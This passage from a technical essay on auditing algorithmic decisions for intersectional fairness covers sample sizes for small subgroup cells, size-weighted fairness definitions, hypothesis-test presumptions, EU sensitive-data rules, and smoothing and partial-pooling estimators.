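| Asian | 508 | 13 |

If the 17% risk applied to every group, the full dataset would contain about 86 Asian patients with kidney injury, and the sample of 511 would contain two. Estimating the false negative rate with a 10-point margin of error requires 97 such patients, so even the full dataset would fall slightly short.

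When Riley and colleagues included ethnicity in the model, the recommended minimum rose to 795 patients. At that size, the 95% interval around an individual's predicted risk would be 13 points wide on average for white patients and 35 points for Asian patients. The average over all patients would be 17 points, which obscures the wide intervals for Asian patients because most of the patients are white. In a second example, a model of diabetic foot ulcers with three yes-or-no predictors, the standard minimum was 453 patients. Narrowing the interval to 10 points for all eight combinations of predictors required 9,126 patients, because one combination was uncommon.

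Sampling the same number of people from each cell requires far fewer people than random sampling. With 97 people in each of 30 cells, an auditor needs 2,910 in total, however rare the smallest group is. If all 30 intervals must be correct at once with 95% confidence, the Bonferroni correction raises the requirement to 248 people per cell, or 7,440 in total.

### The smallest cell that can show a gap

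For some cells, an auditor can tell before looking at the decisions that no result could be significant. Suppose a system rejects a share q of everyone, and the auditor wants to know whether it treats a particular cell worse. The most extreme evidence possible is that it rejected all n people in the cell, which would happen by chance with probability q^n. A two-sided 5% test allows 2.5% in each direction, so the cell must be large enough that

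q^n ≤ 0.025.

If the system rejects 90% of all applicants, the chance that 35 people are all rejected is 0.9^35, or 0.02503. This is just above the 0.025 cut-off, so the cell needs 36 people, all rejected. The minimum is 6 people when the system rejects half of all applicants and 183 when it rejects 98%.

Ferrara and colleagues plot this boundary as a set of curves, one for each overall rejection rate. Each curve shows the lowest share of rejections that would count as a violation in a cell of a given size. Cells smaller than the size at which the curve starts are too small for the test to detect any violation. For an overall rejection rate of 90%, their curve starts at 35 people. The difference of one arises because their Bayesian test starts by assuming that all rejection rates are equally likely. When the system rejects all n people in the cell, this assumption has the same effect as one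 more rejected person, so the relevant probability is 0.9^(n + 1).

The curves also cover groups in which only some members are rejected. In a group of ten, Ferrara and colleagues require 6 rejections if the system rejects 30% of everyone, 8 if it rejects 40% and 9 if it rejects half. An exact test would require 7 in the first case, since 6 or more rejections would occur by chance 4.7% of the time.

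The minimum sample size depends on whether the system favours or disfavours a group. When a system rejects 90% of people, selecting both of a group's two applicants is significant evidence that it favours the group, because this would happen by chance only 1% of the time. Evidence of disfavour takes at least 36 people, even if all are rejected. An audit is therefore slowest to detect harm to a small group when jobs, loans or places are scarce.

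A cell that reaches the minimum size can still be too small for an audit. Suppose the system selects 10% of people overall but only 5% of a cell, an impact ratio of 0.5. With 36 people in the cell, the test detects this disparity only if the system rejects all of them, which would happen 16% of the time (0.95^36). For two cells of equal size with these rates, the power formula gives a required size of 432 people each. In a simulation in *Overcoming the Resolution Limit*, the method detected a planted 15-point gap in about 9% of runs when the group had 5 people and in about 95% when it had 120.

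Fixed minimums such as 30 or 100 people do not take any of this into account. The table shows what estimates cells of various sizes can support when rates are near 50%. The third column assumes a much larger comparison group, and the fourth assumes that 11% of the cell's members are actual positives.

| People in the cell | Margin for the selection rate | Smallest gap detectable with 80% power | Margin for the false negative rate |
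|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | ±18 points | 26 points | wider than the whole scale |
| 100 | ±10 points | 14 points | ±30 points |
| 400 | ±5 points | 7 points | ±15 points |
| 1,000 | ±3 points | 4 points | ±9 points |

A minimum of 100 people per cell is defensible for selection rates near 50% if the auditor only cares about large gaps, but it is far too low for false negative rates. A minimum of 30 is hard to defend for either, although it began as a rule of thumb for when the normal approximation starts to work. Ferrara and colleagues use 30 that way, but they require 30 selected and 30 rejected people, so a cell in a system that rejects 90% of applicants would need about 300 people to qualify for their Wald test. Even then, the test may miss a gap that matters.

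A minimum defined as a share of the data can exclude a large cell from one dataset and include a much smaller cell from another. The 2% threshold in New York City's rules for audits of hiring tools would exclude a cell of 1,900 people from a dataset of 100,000 but include a cell of 10 from a dataset of 500. An auditor setting a minimum would do better to choose the margin or gap that matters, calculate the minimum cell size for each metric, and publish both the chosen margin or gap and the resulting sizes.

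### Counting people instead of records

The formulas assume independent observations, but many datasets contain several records from the same person. Herlihy and colleagues analysed 4,282 audio clips that earlier researchers had used to compare speech-recognition systems on Black and white speakers. Only 105 people recorded them, an average of 41 clips each. A system that has trouble with one speaker's voice will probably make many errors in most of that speaker's clips, so later clips from the same speaker add much less information than the first.

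The loss depends on the correlation ρ between the error rates of two clips from the same speaker. If each record has variance σ², the variance of the average of m records from one person is

(σ²/m) × [1 + (m − 1)ρ].

The first factor is the variance for independent records, and the second, called the *design effect*, is the penalty for correlation. Dividing the number of records by the design effect gives the *effective sample size*:

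effective n = n ÷ [1 + (m − 1)ρ].

With an assumed correlation of 0.2, the design effect for the audio clips is 1 + 39.8 × 0.2, or about 9, so the 4,282 clips provide about as much information as 480 independent ones. That effective sample size would be about 1,430 with a correlation of 0.05 and about 205 with a correlation of 0.5. Each figure would be somewhat lower if some speakers contributed many more clips than others. With a correlation of 0.2 and an even split across the four combinations of race and gender, each cell would have an effective sample size of about 120 clips, from about 26 speakers.

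Recording more clips from the same people would hardly help. With 105 people and a correlation of 0.2 between clips from the same person, the effective sample size can't exceed 105 ÷ 0.2 = 525, however many clips each person records. To get a more reliable estimate for Black women, an auditor has to recruit more of them.

Ignoring the correlation between clips from the same speaker can change an audit's conclusion about intersectional harm. When Herlihy and colleagues treated the clips as independent, they found strong evidence that race and gender interact, meaning that the error rate for a combination of the two differs from what one would predict from each separately. When they averaged each speaker's clips and compared speakers, the evidence for an interaction disappeared, but they still found separate differences by race and by gender.

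Repeated records are less of a concern in the diabetes data. The 73,988 admissions come from 55,157 patients, an average of 1.3 each. If the correlation between records from the same patient is 0.2, the admissions provide about as much information as 69,000 independent records. Repetition greatly reduces the effective sample size only when a few people supply most of the data, as they may in collections of photographs, voice recordings or repeated job applications.

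### Oversampling and reweighting

An auditor who can choose whom to include can fill the small cells by *oversampling*, which means taking a larger share of a small group than of a large one. The estimated rate for each cell remains unbiased as long as the auditor picks people at random within that cell.

Singh and colleagues show that comparing two groups takes the smallest total sample when each group's share is proportional to the standard deviation of its metric. If the two rates are similar, the best split is close to even. In their income example, where Black respondents make up about 7% of the data, the total of 855 applies if the auditor recruits almost as many Black people as white people. A random sample would need about 3,360 people for the same power. To choose the split, the auditor needs rough estimates of the rates, which can come from the model's training data, an earlier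 audit or a small pilot study.

Any figure that combines cells requires reweighting, because the sample no longer resembles the population. Each person's weight is their cell's share of the population divided by its share of the sample. In an audit with 97 people in each of 30 cells, a cell that makes up 0.5% of the population makes up 3.3% of the sample, so each of its members gets a weight of 0.15. Without the weights, an overall selection rate, or a rate for all women, would depend too much on the rarest groups.

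The weights reduce the precision of combined figures. If an auditor samples 97 people from a cell with 0.5% of the population and 97 from everyone else, the overall rate is about as precise as one from a random sample of 98. The people in the small cell add almost nothing to that precision, but they are needed to estimate the cell's own rate.

Oversampling is easiest when the records already contain the protected attributes. Otherwise the auditor must first ask people about them, and finding 97 members of a 0.5% cell means asking roughly 19,400 people. Oversampling can still save a lot of money, because only those 97 need the expensive follow-up, such as finding out whether a rejected applicant would have done the job well. If only six people in a cell applied, no sampling plan can add more, but the employer can wait for more applicants or combine several years of records, provided that the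 selection procedure has not changed.

The best-known benchmark built for this purpose is *Gender Shades* (2018), in which Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested commercial software that classifies faces by gender. They gathered portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries rather than use an existing photo collection dominated by light-skinned men. This gave them substantial numbers of people in all four combinations of gender and skin tone (darker or lighter). An even split would put about 318 people in each group, enough for a margin of error of at most 5.5 percentage points. According to Herlihy and colleagues' account of the study, the classifiers had much higher error rates for darker-skinned women than for the other groups.

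That design works well for detecting large gaps between four groups, but it would not work for thirty. Its sample also consists of politicians, whose official portraits could be easier or harder to classify than the photographs that customers submit. Singh and colleagues advise auditors to define the target population first, usually the people the system will make decisions about, and to limit their conclusions to the population they sampled.

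### Accurate attributes and outcomes

More data will not correct errors in the attributes or outcomes. Small cells are especially vulnerable to errors in group membership, because even at a low error rate, people wrongly assigned to a cell can outnumber its true members. Suppose a cell contains 500 of 100,000 people, and an auditor who infers ethnicity from surnames wrongly assigns 1% of everyone else to it. The cell would then appear to have 1,495 members and look large enough to analyse, but only a third of them would belong there. A true gap of 20 points would shrink to about 7, and the auditor would need roughly nine times as many people to detect it.

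Outcome labels raise a similar problem. Herlihy and colleagues warn that many audits can only measure a stand-in for what matters, such as arrests instead of offences or medical spending instead of medical need. If the stand-in is less accurate for one group than for another, the audit can precisely estimate the wrong disparity. Some of the budget for a larger sample may therefore be better spent on asking people to describe themselves and checking a random subset of outcomes by hand.

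### Access to sensitive data in the EU

European auditors also need legal permission to use some of the attributes. EU data protection law generally prohibits processing special categories of personal data, which include racial or ethnic origin and health but not sex or age. The original AI Act made a limited exception in Article 10(5), which van Bekkum (2024) analyzes in *Using sensitive data to de-bias AI systems*. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* amended the Act in July 2026. According to IAPP's *Rewriting the rules of AI*, the changes entered into force on July 27 and extended the legal basis for using sensitive data in bias checks.

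The new Article 4a of the AI Act allows providers of high-risk AI systems to process special categories of data "exceptionally", where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias (Osborne Clarke, *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026, a marked-up copy of the Act). Its second paragraph extends the permission to organisations that use high-risk systems and to providers and users of other AI systems and models, but only to address biases that are likely to affect health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination. That paragraph creates no duty to check for bias.

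Six conditions apply to everyone who relies on the article:

- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be effective for the purpose.
- Technical limits on reuse and state-of-the-art privacy measures, including pseudonymisation, protect the data.
- Only authorised people have access, under strict and documented controls.
- No other party receives the data or has access to it.
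- The organisation deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
- Its records explain why the processing was strictly necessary and why other data would not have been enough.

The European data protection authorities had asked for such limits in a joint opinion on the draft in January. According to National Law Review, they recommended that the processing remain strictly necessary, with a clearly defined scope and robust safeguards.

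The permission only partly solves the problem of sparse cells. A sample-size calculation could help an employer explain why it needs ethnicity data on several hundred applicants instead of a few dozen. But the most obvious way to fill a small cell is to combine records from several employers, and the ban on access by other parties appears to rule that out for the sensitive fields. The deletion rule also makes it harder to accumulate records over several years. Employers could share only the counts for each cell, but a report that a firm rejected all six of its Roma applicants may reveal what happened to people whom colleagues or neighbours can identify.

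## Arguments about fairness definitions that discount small groups

Auditors who cannot get more data on a small cell can instead change what they estimate. Several researchers have defined intersectional fairness so that small groups count for less or are excluded, which means it can be estimated from a dataset of ordinary size. But a system can meet such a definition and still treat a small group very badly.

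### Weighting each gap by group size

Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017), in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, describe a classifier that accepts only black men and white women. In a population split evenly by race and sex, it accepts half of each race and half of each sex, so comparisons by one attribute reveal nothing, although it rejects every black woman and every white man. To catch such cases, they give each group a score:

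score = group's share of the population × |group's selection rate − overall selection rate|.

The classifier is fair under this definition if no group's score exceeds a chosen tolerance. In the example, each of the four cells has a share of 0.25 and a gap of 0.5, so each scores 0.125.

Multiplying out the score shows why it is easy to estimate:

score = |P(in group and selected) − P(in group) × P(selected)|.

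All three probabilities are shares of the whole dataset, so none has a small denominator. If a cell contains a fraction a of n people and its true selection rate is p, the standard error of its estimated rate is √(p(1 − p)/(an)). Multiplying by a gives √(a × p(1 − p)/n), which gets smaller as the cell does. For the 6 Hispanic women over 80 among 5,000 diabetes patients, a true referral rate of 50% gives a standard error of about 0.2 for the rate but only about 0.0002 for the score.

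Kearns and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the estimated scores of all groups are close to the true ones at once. The error depends on the total sample size and on how complex the collection of groups is, but not on the size of the smallest group. Under Hoeffding's inequality, for example, estimating one share of the population to within 0.01 with 95% confidence takes at most about 18,400 people, and estimating a share for each of the 2,592 European cells takes at most about 57,700. But the average cell contains 0.04% of the population, so the permitted error is 26 times the cell's share. The estimate is accurate mainly because the score of such a small cell is near zero however the system treats it.

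The same arithmetic removes protection from small groups. A gap between two rates cannot exceed 1, so a group with less than 1% of the population always scores below 0.01. With a tolerance of 0.01, the definition gives that group no protection. In practice the cut-off is usually higher. If a hospital refers 30% of patients overall, refusing everyone in a group produces a gap of 0.30, which stays within the tolerance for any group below 3.3% of the population. The average cell in the diabetes sample falls below that cut-off, with 156 of 5,000 patients (3.1%).

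In *Differential Fairness*, Islam, Keya and colleagues (2023) calculated the score separately for groups in the Adult census data and found that it tended to rise with group size. The result depends only on the worst score, so a small minority will rarely affect it. They propose differential fairness instead, which does not depend on group size, but its estimates can become infinite or undefined in sparse cells.

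### Size thresholds and random pairs

Another approach is to leave out small groups entirely. A predictor is calibrated for a group if about 20% of the members it assigns a 20% risk turn out to have the outcome, and likewise for other risk levels. In *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*, Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017) introduced *multicalibration*, which requires approximate calibration for every group in a large collection, as long as the group makes up at least a minimum share of the population. They argue that protecting every possible subpopulation would essentially require perfect predictions, which nobody can learn from a small sample. In their main result, lowering the minimum share from 10% to 1% multiplies the bound on the required sample by about 32.

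Molina and Loiseau (2022), in *Bounding and Approximating Intersectional Fairness through Marginal Fairness*, instead limit how often large disparities occur across the population. Their definition, *probable intersectional fairness*, works as follows:

1. Draw an outcome at random, such as selection or rejection, according to how common it is.
2. Draw two people independently from those who received that outcome.
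3. Compare the probabilities of the outcome in their two cells, using the absolute log ratio.

The classifier is fair at levels ε and δ if the log ratio exceeds ε in at most a share δ of such draws. If δ is zero and every outcome is possible in every cell, this definition becomes differential fairness. Molina and Loiseau suggest that an algorithm that discriminates against one person in a thousand is fair to an extent, and that the decision maker might compensate the few people affected.

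An example with 991 groups shows the advantage of probable fairness over size weighting. One group has 1% of the population and the other 990 have 0.1% each. At first, the classifier selects everyone in the largest group and half of each small one. If it then selects everyone in 495 of the small groups and nobody in the other 495, the gap from the overall rate rises from half a percentage point to about 50 points for 99% of the population. The worst size-weighted score stays at 0.00495 because it comes from the largest group in both cases, whereas the probable fairness measure changes.

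This criticism depends on which groups the auditor scores. If the auditor also included the union of the 495 rejected groups, that union would score about 0.25 and fail by a wide margin. Kearns and colleagues allow such broad groups when a simple rule based on the protected attributes defines them. Small cells can therefore gain some protection from larger groups that suffer the same treatment, but not when only a single small cell is treated badly.

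Probable fairness can also miss disparities that affect small groups. It draws pairs from people who received the same outcome, so a group that is rarely selected rarely appears in pairs of selected people. Suppose an employer selects 3% of a cell that makes up 5% of applicants, and 30% of everyone else. The log ratio for selection is 2.3, but only 0.3% of draws produce it. The log ratio for rejection is 0.33. With ε at 0.4 and δ at 1%, the employer passes despite an impact ratio of 0.1.

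### When single-attribute data are enough

Molina and Loiseau prove that an auditor can work out intersectional disparities from comparisons by race alone and sex alone if the protected attributes are independent of each other, both in the whole population and among the people who received any given outcome. Small cells would matter much less when both conditions hold.

For selection, Bayes' rule then gives a cell's rate as the overall rate multiplied by one factor for each attribute:

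P(selected | cell) = P(selected) × product over attributes of [P(selected | attribute value) ÷ P(selected)].

Impact ratios therefore multiply, and log ratios add. If women have an impact ratio of 0.85 compared with men, and minority applicants have a ratio of 0.85 compared with majority applicants, then minority women have a ratio of 0.72 compared with majority men. Both single-attribute comparisons pass the four-fifths rule, but the comparison between minority women and majority men does not.

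That calculation requires the protected attributes to be independent only among all applicants and among those selected. Differential fairness also covers rejections, so the attributes must be independent among the rejected too. For a yes-or-no decision, all three conditions can hold only if at most one attribute is related to the decision. For example, if sex and minority status were unrelated within each set, but women and minority applicants were both rarer among the selected than among the rejected, the two attributes would be related in the whole pool, which violates the first condition. Molina and Loiseau acknowledge that their conditions almost never hold in practice.

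Their counterexample has two attributes and four cells of equal size. With illustrative labels, the selection rates are:

| | Group A | Group B | Both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 25% | 75% | 50% |
| Men | 75% | 25% | 50% |
| Everyone | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Sex and group are unrelated in the population, but not among the people selected, three-quarters of whom are women from group B or men from group A. Selection rates are equal between the sexes and between the groups, but the best-treated cells have three times the selection rate of the worst-treated, so the intersectional epsilon is log 3, or 1.10.

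When the two independence conditions fail, Molina and Loiseau can still bound the disparity for all but a share δ of draws. The bound is the sum of the single-attribute log ratios, for whichever outcome makes that sum largest, plus a penalty of 2√2 × s ÷ √δ, where s measures how far the attributes are from meeting the conditions. Estimating s is easier than estimating the rate in the smallest cell because it uses the whole dataset. In the counterexample, s is about 0.48, and with δ at 10% the bound is 4.25, which allows a ratio of about 70 between cells when the true ratio is 3.

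Using 1990 US census records with eight protected attributes at a time, Molina and Loiseau found that the sum without the penalty was reasonably close to the true disparity on average, but that the bounds were loose. They improved the approximation by combining some attributes, such as race and sex, into one wherever the data had enough people in each combination. An auditor could use the sum as a rough guess for cells with no data, but the counterexample shows that a low sum does not prove a system is fair.

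### Three requirements for a definition

Himmelreich and colleagues propose three requirements for handling small groups. *Minimal justice* rules out leaving a group unprotected because it is small. *Consistent conceptualization* requires fairness to mean the same thing for groups of all sizes. *Incentive compatibility* requires that developers have no reason to avoid collecting data on small groups.

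Size weighting fails the requirement of minimal justice because a tolerance of 0.01 allows any treatment of a group below 1%. Multicalibration fails it for every group below its minimum share, although the developer must choose that share openly. Probable fairness also fails it. If a cell makes up less than 0.5% of the people who received each outcome, its members appear in fewer than 1% of pairs, so a δ of 1% can allow any disparity they face. Differential fairness meets the requirement in principle, but an auditor often cannot estimate it.

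Size weighting is also inconsistent across groups. A tolerance of 0.01 permits a gap of 2 percentage points for a group with half the population, 10 points for a group with a tenth of it, and 50 points for a group with 2%. Multicalibration applies the same margin of error to all groups above the minimum share and sets no limit for groups below it. Probable fairness uses the same ε for every pair, but the permitted exceptions can all involve one small group.

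The data-collection example concerns a developer's incentive to avoid collecting more data on a small group. Suppose a group has a gap of 0.7 and makes up 1% of the dataset. Its weighted score is 0.7 × 0.01 = 0.007, which passes at a tolerance of 0.01. If the developer collects more data until the group makes up 20%, the score becomes 0.7 × 0.20 = 0.14, and the same system fails. The paper gives the second score as 0.014, evidently a misprint. This calculation also holds the gap at 0.7, but the overall rate would move towards the group's own rate as the group grew. That would shrink the gap to about 0.57 and the score to 0.11, and the system would still fail.

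Part of this incentive comes from using the group's share of the dataset instead of its share of the population. If the group makes up 1% of the population, an auditor can oversample it and then reweight, which leaves the score at 0.007. Collecting more data on the group then no longer worsens the developer's score, but the definition still doesn't protect the group from a 70-point gap.

### The case for weighting by size

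Size weighting is easier to justify if the aim is to reduce the total number of people affected. Multiplying a group's score by the population size gives the number of decisions that would have to change for the group to match the overall rate. In a population of 100,000, that is 700 decisions for a group of 1% with a 70-point gap, and 2,000 for a group of 40% with a 5-point gap. A regulator with the resources to correct only one gap might reasonably choose the second. Islam and colleagues note that total utilitarianism, which seeks the greatest sum of welfare, could justify this choice, though it also accepts severe unfairness to a few people if enough others benefit.

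However, limiting the worst single score does not limit total harm. In the example with 991 groups, the classifier rejects nearly half the population because of group membership without raising the worst score. The utilitarian argument supports adding up the affected people across groups, which the definition does not do.

Kearns and colleagues also argue that no one can demand equal rates for every conceivable group, because any imperfect classifier is unfair to the group of everyone it misclassified. This is a good reason to restrict the collection of groups, but it does not justify discounting Hispanic women over 80. An auditor can specify that group before seeing any decisions, which rules out choosing its members to fit the errors.

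Size weighting is most useful for searching through many groups. Němeček, Kozdoba and colleagues (2026), in *Intersectional Fairness via Mixed-Integer Optimization*, chose it partly because auditors can estimate it reliably from sparse data. They prove that it identifies the same worst group as a measure called Maximum Subgroup Discrepancy, which compares each group's share of the selected with its share of the rejected. They concede that the approach is inadequate for mitigating intersectional bias because it neglects groups with small samples, but they think checking every group with enough data is still worthwhile. They also invoke the philosopher John Rawls in aiming to help the most disadvantaged groups. That aim fits poorly with a score that can rank a mild disparity in a large group above the total exclusion of a small one. Size weighting is therefore a sensible way to decide which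 groups to examine first, but not a sound basis for certifying a system as fair.

### Who bears the burden of proof

Himmelreich and colleagues sketch an alternative based on simple hypothesis tests and evaluate it against their requirements, partly with empirical evidence. The system must meet the same standard for every group, and group size affects only how strong the evidence is. One test treats performance as adequate unless the data show otherwise, and the other treats it as inadequate unless the data show otherwise.

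Suppose the standard requires the system to decide correctly for at least 80% of the people in each cell. The table gives results for exact one-sided tests at the 5% level.

| | Cell of 20 | Cell of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Presuming adequacy: system fails with | 12 or fewer correct | 778 or fewer correct |
| Presuming inadequacy: system passes with | all 20 correct | 822 or more correct |
| Chance of catching a system with 70% accuracy, presuming adequacy | 23% | over 99.9% |
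| Chance of clearing a system with 90% accuracy, presuming inadequacy | 12% | over 99.9% |

The choice of presumption affects the conclusion for the large cell only if between 779 and 821 decisions are correct, but it determines the conclusion for the small cell whenever 13 to 19 are correct, a range that includes most of the results an auditor is likely to see.

Presuming adequacy puts the burden of undetected errors on small groups. If a system is right for only 70% of a cell of 20 people, the test misses the problem 77% of the time, and people in that cell continue to suffer the errors. The presumption also gives the developer of a poor system a reason not to collect more data, because increasing the cell to 100 people would raise the chance of detection from 23% to 70%. The test therefore applies a consistent standard but creates a bad incentive. It meets the requirement of minimal justice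 only weakly, because it excludes no group for its share of the population but gives little practical protection to a group with very few people in the sample.

The significant-excess score in *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* rests on the same presumption, since it counts a group only when the data establish a disparity. The paper also applies this reasoning to training, using a method that largely suppresses a group's fairness penalty until the evidence of a disparity passes a threshold. This keeps the model from losing accuracy to correct gaps that are only noise. But if a small group has a real disparity that the data cannot establish, training will do little to correct it.

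Presuming inadequacy shifts the burden to developers. A system that is right 90% of the time, well above the 80% standard, fails the test 88% of the time in a cell of 20 people. Cells with fewer than 14 people cannot pass even if every decision is correct, because a system that is right only 80% of the time still has a more than 5% chance (0.8^13) of getting all 13 decisions right. At least 8 of the 32 cells in the diabetes sample are that small. But the developer of a good system has a strong reason to collect more data, since the 90% system's chance of passing rises from 12% with 20 people to 88% with 100.

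Passing the test in every cell is much harder. With 30 independent cells of 100 people each, a system with 90% accuracy in all of them would pass every test only about 2% of the time. With 200 people per cell, it would pass them all about three-quarters of the time. The requirement could also hurt small groups if a developer responded by withdrawing a useful system or declining to serve groups for which it could not prove adequate performance.

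The better presumption depends on which mistake does more harm and on who can obtain more data. Presuming inadequacy seems reasonable for a hospital referral system whose developer could recruit more patients, because the developer, unlike the patients, can act on a failed test. That presumption is harder to defend when a group has only a dozen members in the whole population, since the developer could never collect enough data to pass.

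## Simulations with known disparities: smoothing and partial pooling

A hypothesis test on six applicants is usually inconclusive, so an auditor who still wants an estimate has to add information. Smoothing adds invented decisions to each cell, and partial pooling adds evidence from other cells. Both replace the observed rate with an adjusted one, but with real records the auditor can't check whether the adjusted rate is closer to the true rate, which is unknown. In a simulation, the researcher sets the true rates, generates many datasets from them and measures how far each estimate is from the true rate.

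The error has two parts. *Bias* is the average error over many datasets, and *variance* measures how much the estimate moves from one dataset to the next. Researchers often combine them:

mean squared error = bias² + variance.

A cell's raw selection rate is unbiased, so all of its error is variance. Smoothing and pooling reduce the variance but add some bias.

### The smoothing constant

For a cell of n people and K possible outcomes, smoothing estimates the probability of an outcome as

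(count + α) ÷ (n + α × K).

The constant α is the number of imaginary people the auditor adds to each outcome. Islam and colleagues, who use this formula for differential fairness, derive it from a Dirichlet prior, which describes initial beliefs about a set of probabilities that add up to 1. The auditor starts with a prior that favours no outcome, updates it with the cell's counts, and uses the resulting probability that the next person will receive each outcome as the estimate.

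In the hiring example, the employer selected 0 of 6 applicants in the small cell and 60 of 200 in the large one. The table shows how the results change with α.

| α | Estimated rate, small cell | Impact ratio | Epsilon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.2% | 0.006 | 5.20 |
| 0.1 | 1.6% | 0.05 | 2.92 |
| 0.5 | 7.1% | 0.24 | 1.44 |
| 1 | 12.5% | 0.41 | 0.88 |
| 3 | 25.0% | 0.82 | 0.20 |

Depending on the smoothing constant, the same six rejections in the tiny cell can yield an estimated rate that suggests near-total exclusion or one that passes the four-fifths rule. Over the same range of constants, the large cell's estimated rate moves only from 30.0% to 30.6%.

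A small constant is an extreme prior belief, even though it may seem more neutral. Setting α to 1 treats all selection rates as equally likely before the auditor sees any data, while setting it to 0.1 implies a 64% prior probability that the employer selects either less than 1% or more than 99% of the group.

When a cell has a zero count, ratios of selection rates are sensitive to the smoothing constant α even if the cell is large. If the employer had selected nobody from a second cell of 200, epsilon would be 4.1 with α at 1 and 6.4 with α at 0.1. The difference between the two selection rates would be about 30 percentage points with either value of α, so the difference is safer to report.

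Smoothing also pulls every rate towards an even split between the outcomes, which is 50% for a yes-or-no decision. This can reverse a comparison when selection is rare. If an employer selects 4 of 200 applicants in one cell and none of 6 in another, an α of 1 gives estimates of 2.5% and 12.5%, so the group with no selections appears to have five times the other group's selection rate.

Islam and colleagues note that smoothed estimates can still be unstable when a classifier gives nearly everyone the same outcome. They instead add up the classifier's predicted probabilities rather than its decisions. If the classifier gave each of the six applicants a 20% chance of selection, the cell's count would be 1.2 instead of 0. These "soft counts" are less erratic, but they reflect scores rather than decisions, so all six applicants may still have fallen below the cut-off.

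### A simulation with one sparse cell

In *Auditing and Achieving Intersectional Fairness in Classification Problems*, Morina, Oliinyk and colleagues (2019) compared three estimators of epsilon on synthetic data. Two protected attributes divided the people into six cells. The sparse cell held 5% of the people, each with a 5% chance of the favourable outcome. The largest cell held 55%, each with a 95% chance, and the other four cells held 10% apiece, with a 50% chance for each person. The true epsilon was therefore log(0.95 ÷ 0.05), or about 2.94.

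The estimators worked as follows:

- The *empirical* estimator applied the smoothing formula once, with a constant of 0.01 to avoid division by zero. The comparison included no completely unsmoothed estimator.
- The *bootstrap* estimator did the same on 1,000 resampled datasets and averaged the results.
- The *Bayesian* estimator used a prior constant of 1/3, drew 1,000 sets of plausible rates from the updated distribution, computed epsilon for each set and averaged.

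Morina and colleagues measured each estimator's mean squared error over 1,000 datasets of each size. The Bayesian estimator had the lowest error at every size. The bootstrap did slightly worse than the empirical estimator on small datasets because some resamples contained few or no people from the sparse cell. Ferrara and colleagues warn against bootstrap intervals at extremely small sample sizes. The empirical estimator needed by far the least computing but gave no measure of uncertainty, and the Bayesian estimator was generally faster than the bootstrap.

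The Bayesian estimator probably does better largely because its constant is larger. Suppose a dataset of 200 people has ten in the sparse cell, none with the favourable outcome, which would happen in about 60% of cells of that size. The empirical estimate of epsilon is 6.9 and the Bayesian estimate is about 5.4. But the simple smoothing formula with the Bayesian constant of 1/3 gives 3.4, which is closer to the truth than either. With a constant of 0.01, the Bayesian average would exceed 100, because many of the simulated rates would be almost zero. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that Bayesian averaging is better than simple smoothing, though the Bayesian method does provide an interval.

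Morina and colleagues also prove that the empirical and Bayesian estimators approach the true epsilon as the dataset grows, whatever the smoothing constant, but this helps little with a cell of six. When they audited an income classifier on the Adult data by sex, age and race, epsilon for false positive rates was about 8.1, so one group's rate was about 3,400 times another's. A ratio that large probably comes from a cell with no false positives, where the estimated rate depends mostly on the smoothing constant.

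### How partial pooling works

Partial pooling pulls a small cell towards the rate of the other cells instead of 50%, and it uses the data to decide how far. The estimate is a weighted average:

pooled rate = w × cell's own rate + (1 − w) × overall rate,

where

w = between-cell variance ÷ (between-cell variance + sampling variance).

The between-cell variance measures how much the true rates differ from cell to cell. The sampling variance is the squared standard error of the cell's own rate. A cell's own estimate gets more weight when the cell is large or when the true rates differ widely. Statisticians call the method *empirical Bayes* when they estimate the between-cell variance from the same data.

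Suppose the small cell belongs to an audit with many cells, an overall selection rate of 30% and a between-cell variance of 0.01, so that the true rates typically lie about 10 percentage points from the average. The variance of a single decision is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. For the cell of six, the sampling variance is 0.21 ÷ 6 = 0.035, and the weight on the cell's own rate of 0 is 0.01 ÷ 0.045, or 22%. The pooled estimate is then 0.22 × 0 + 0.78 × 0.30, or about 23%. For a cell of 200, the weight on its own rate is 90%.

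This has the same effect as adding 21 imaginary applicants to each cell, 30% of whom the employer selected. The number 21 is the ratio of the two variances, 0.21 ÷ 0.01, so partial pooling is a form of smoothing with a constant estimated from the data. Some methods don't estimate the constant. *MESD* (2026), which proposes a metric for comparing a model's explanations across groups, uses the weight n ÷ (n + λ), where λ controls the amount of pooling. Picking λ by hand is as arbitrary as picking α.

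Estimating the between-cell variance requires a reasonable number of cells, and errors in it affect every small cell. The estimate for the cell of six would be 14% if the true rates typically differed from the average by 20 points instead of 10, and 28% if they differed by 5 points. An estimated variance of zero would give all the cells the same rate, so the audit would show no disparities.

### Groups that fare unusually badly

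Pooling treats an unusual result in a small cell as mostly chance. That is usually right, but a small group that the employer really does treat badly will look much better off than it is. Leckie, Bell and colleagues (2025), in *The Statistical Advantages of Multilevel Analysis of Individual Heterogeneity and Discriminatory Accuracy*, give the bias as

bias = −(1 − w) × (true value − value the estimate is pulled towards).

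If the employer's true selection rate for the group of six is 5%, the bias is −0.78 × (5 − 30), or about 19 points upwards. The pooled estimate would average 24%, which just passes the four-fifths rule against a rate of 30%. For a cell of five or fewer people, the pooled estimate would pass even if the employer rejected everyone in it.

| True rate in a cell of six | Typical error, raw rate | Typical error, pooled rate |
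|---|---|---|
| 30% | 19 points | 4 points |
| 5% | 9 points | 20 points |

For cells of this size, pooling reduces the mean squared error when the true rate is between about 13% and 55%. If the true rates follow a normal distribution around 30%, with a standard deviation of 10 points, about 95% of cells fall in that range and nearly all the rest fall below it. Pooling therefore makes the audit's estimates more accurate overall but less accurate for the few groups with the lowest selection rates, which are the ones an auditor most wants to find.

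Leckie and colleagues describe a similar case with a continuous outcome. For a group of ten whose true mean is 0.7 standard deviations below average, pooling towards the overall mean gives a mean squared error of 0.099, compared with 0.085 for the group's plain average.

Reporting an interval reduces the danger. For the cell of six, an approximate 95% interval around the pooled estimate runs from 6% to 41%, so readers can at least see that the true rate could be far below 23%. Choosing a better value to pull the cell towards can also help.

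### MAIHDA and additive predictions

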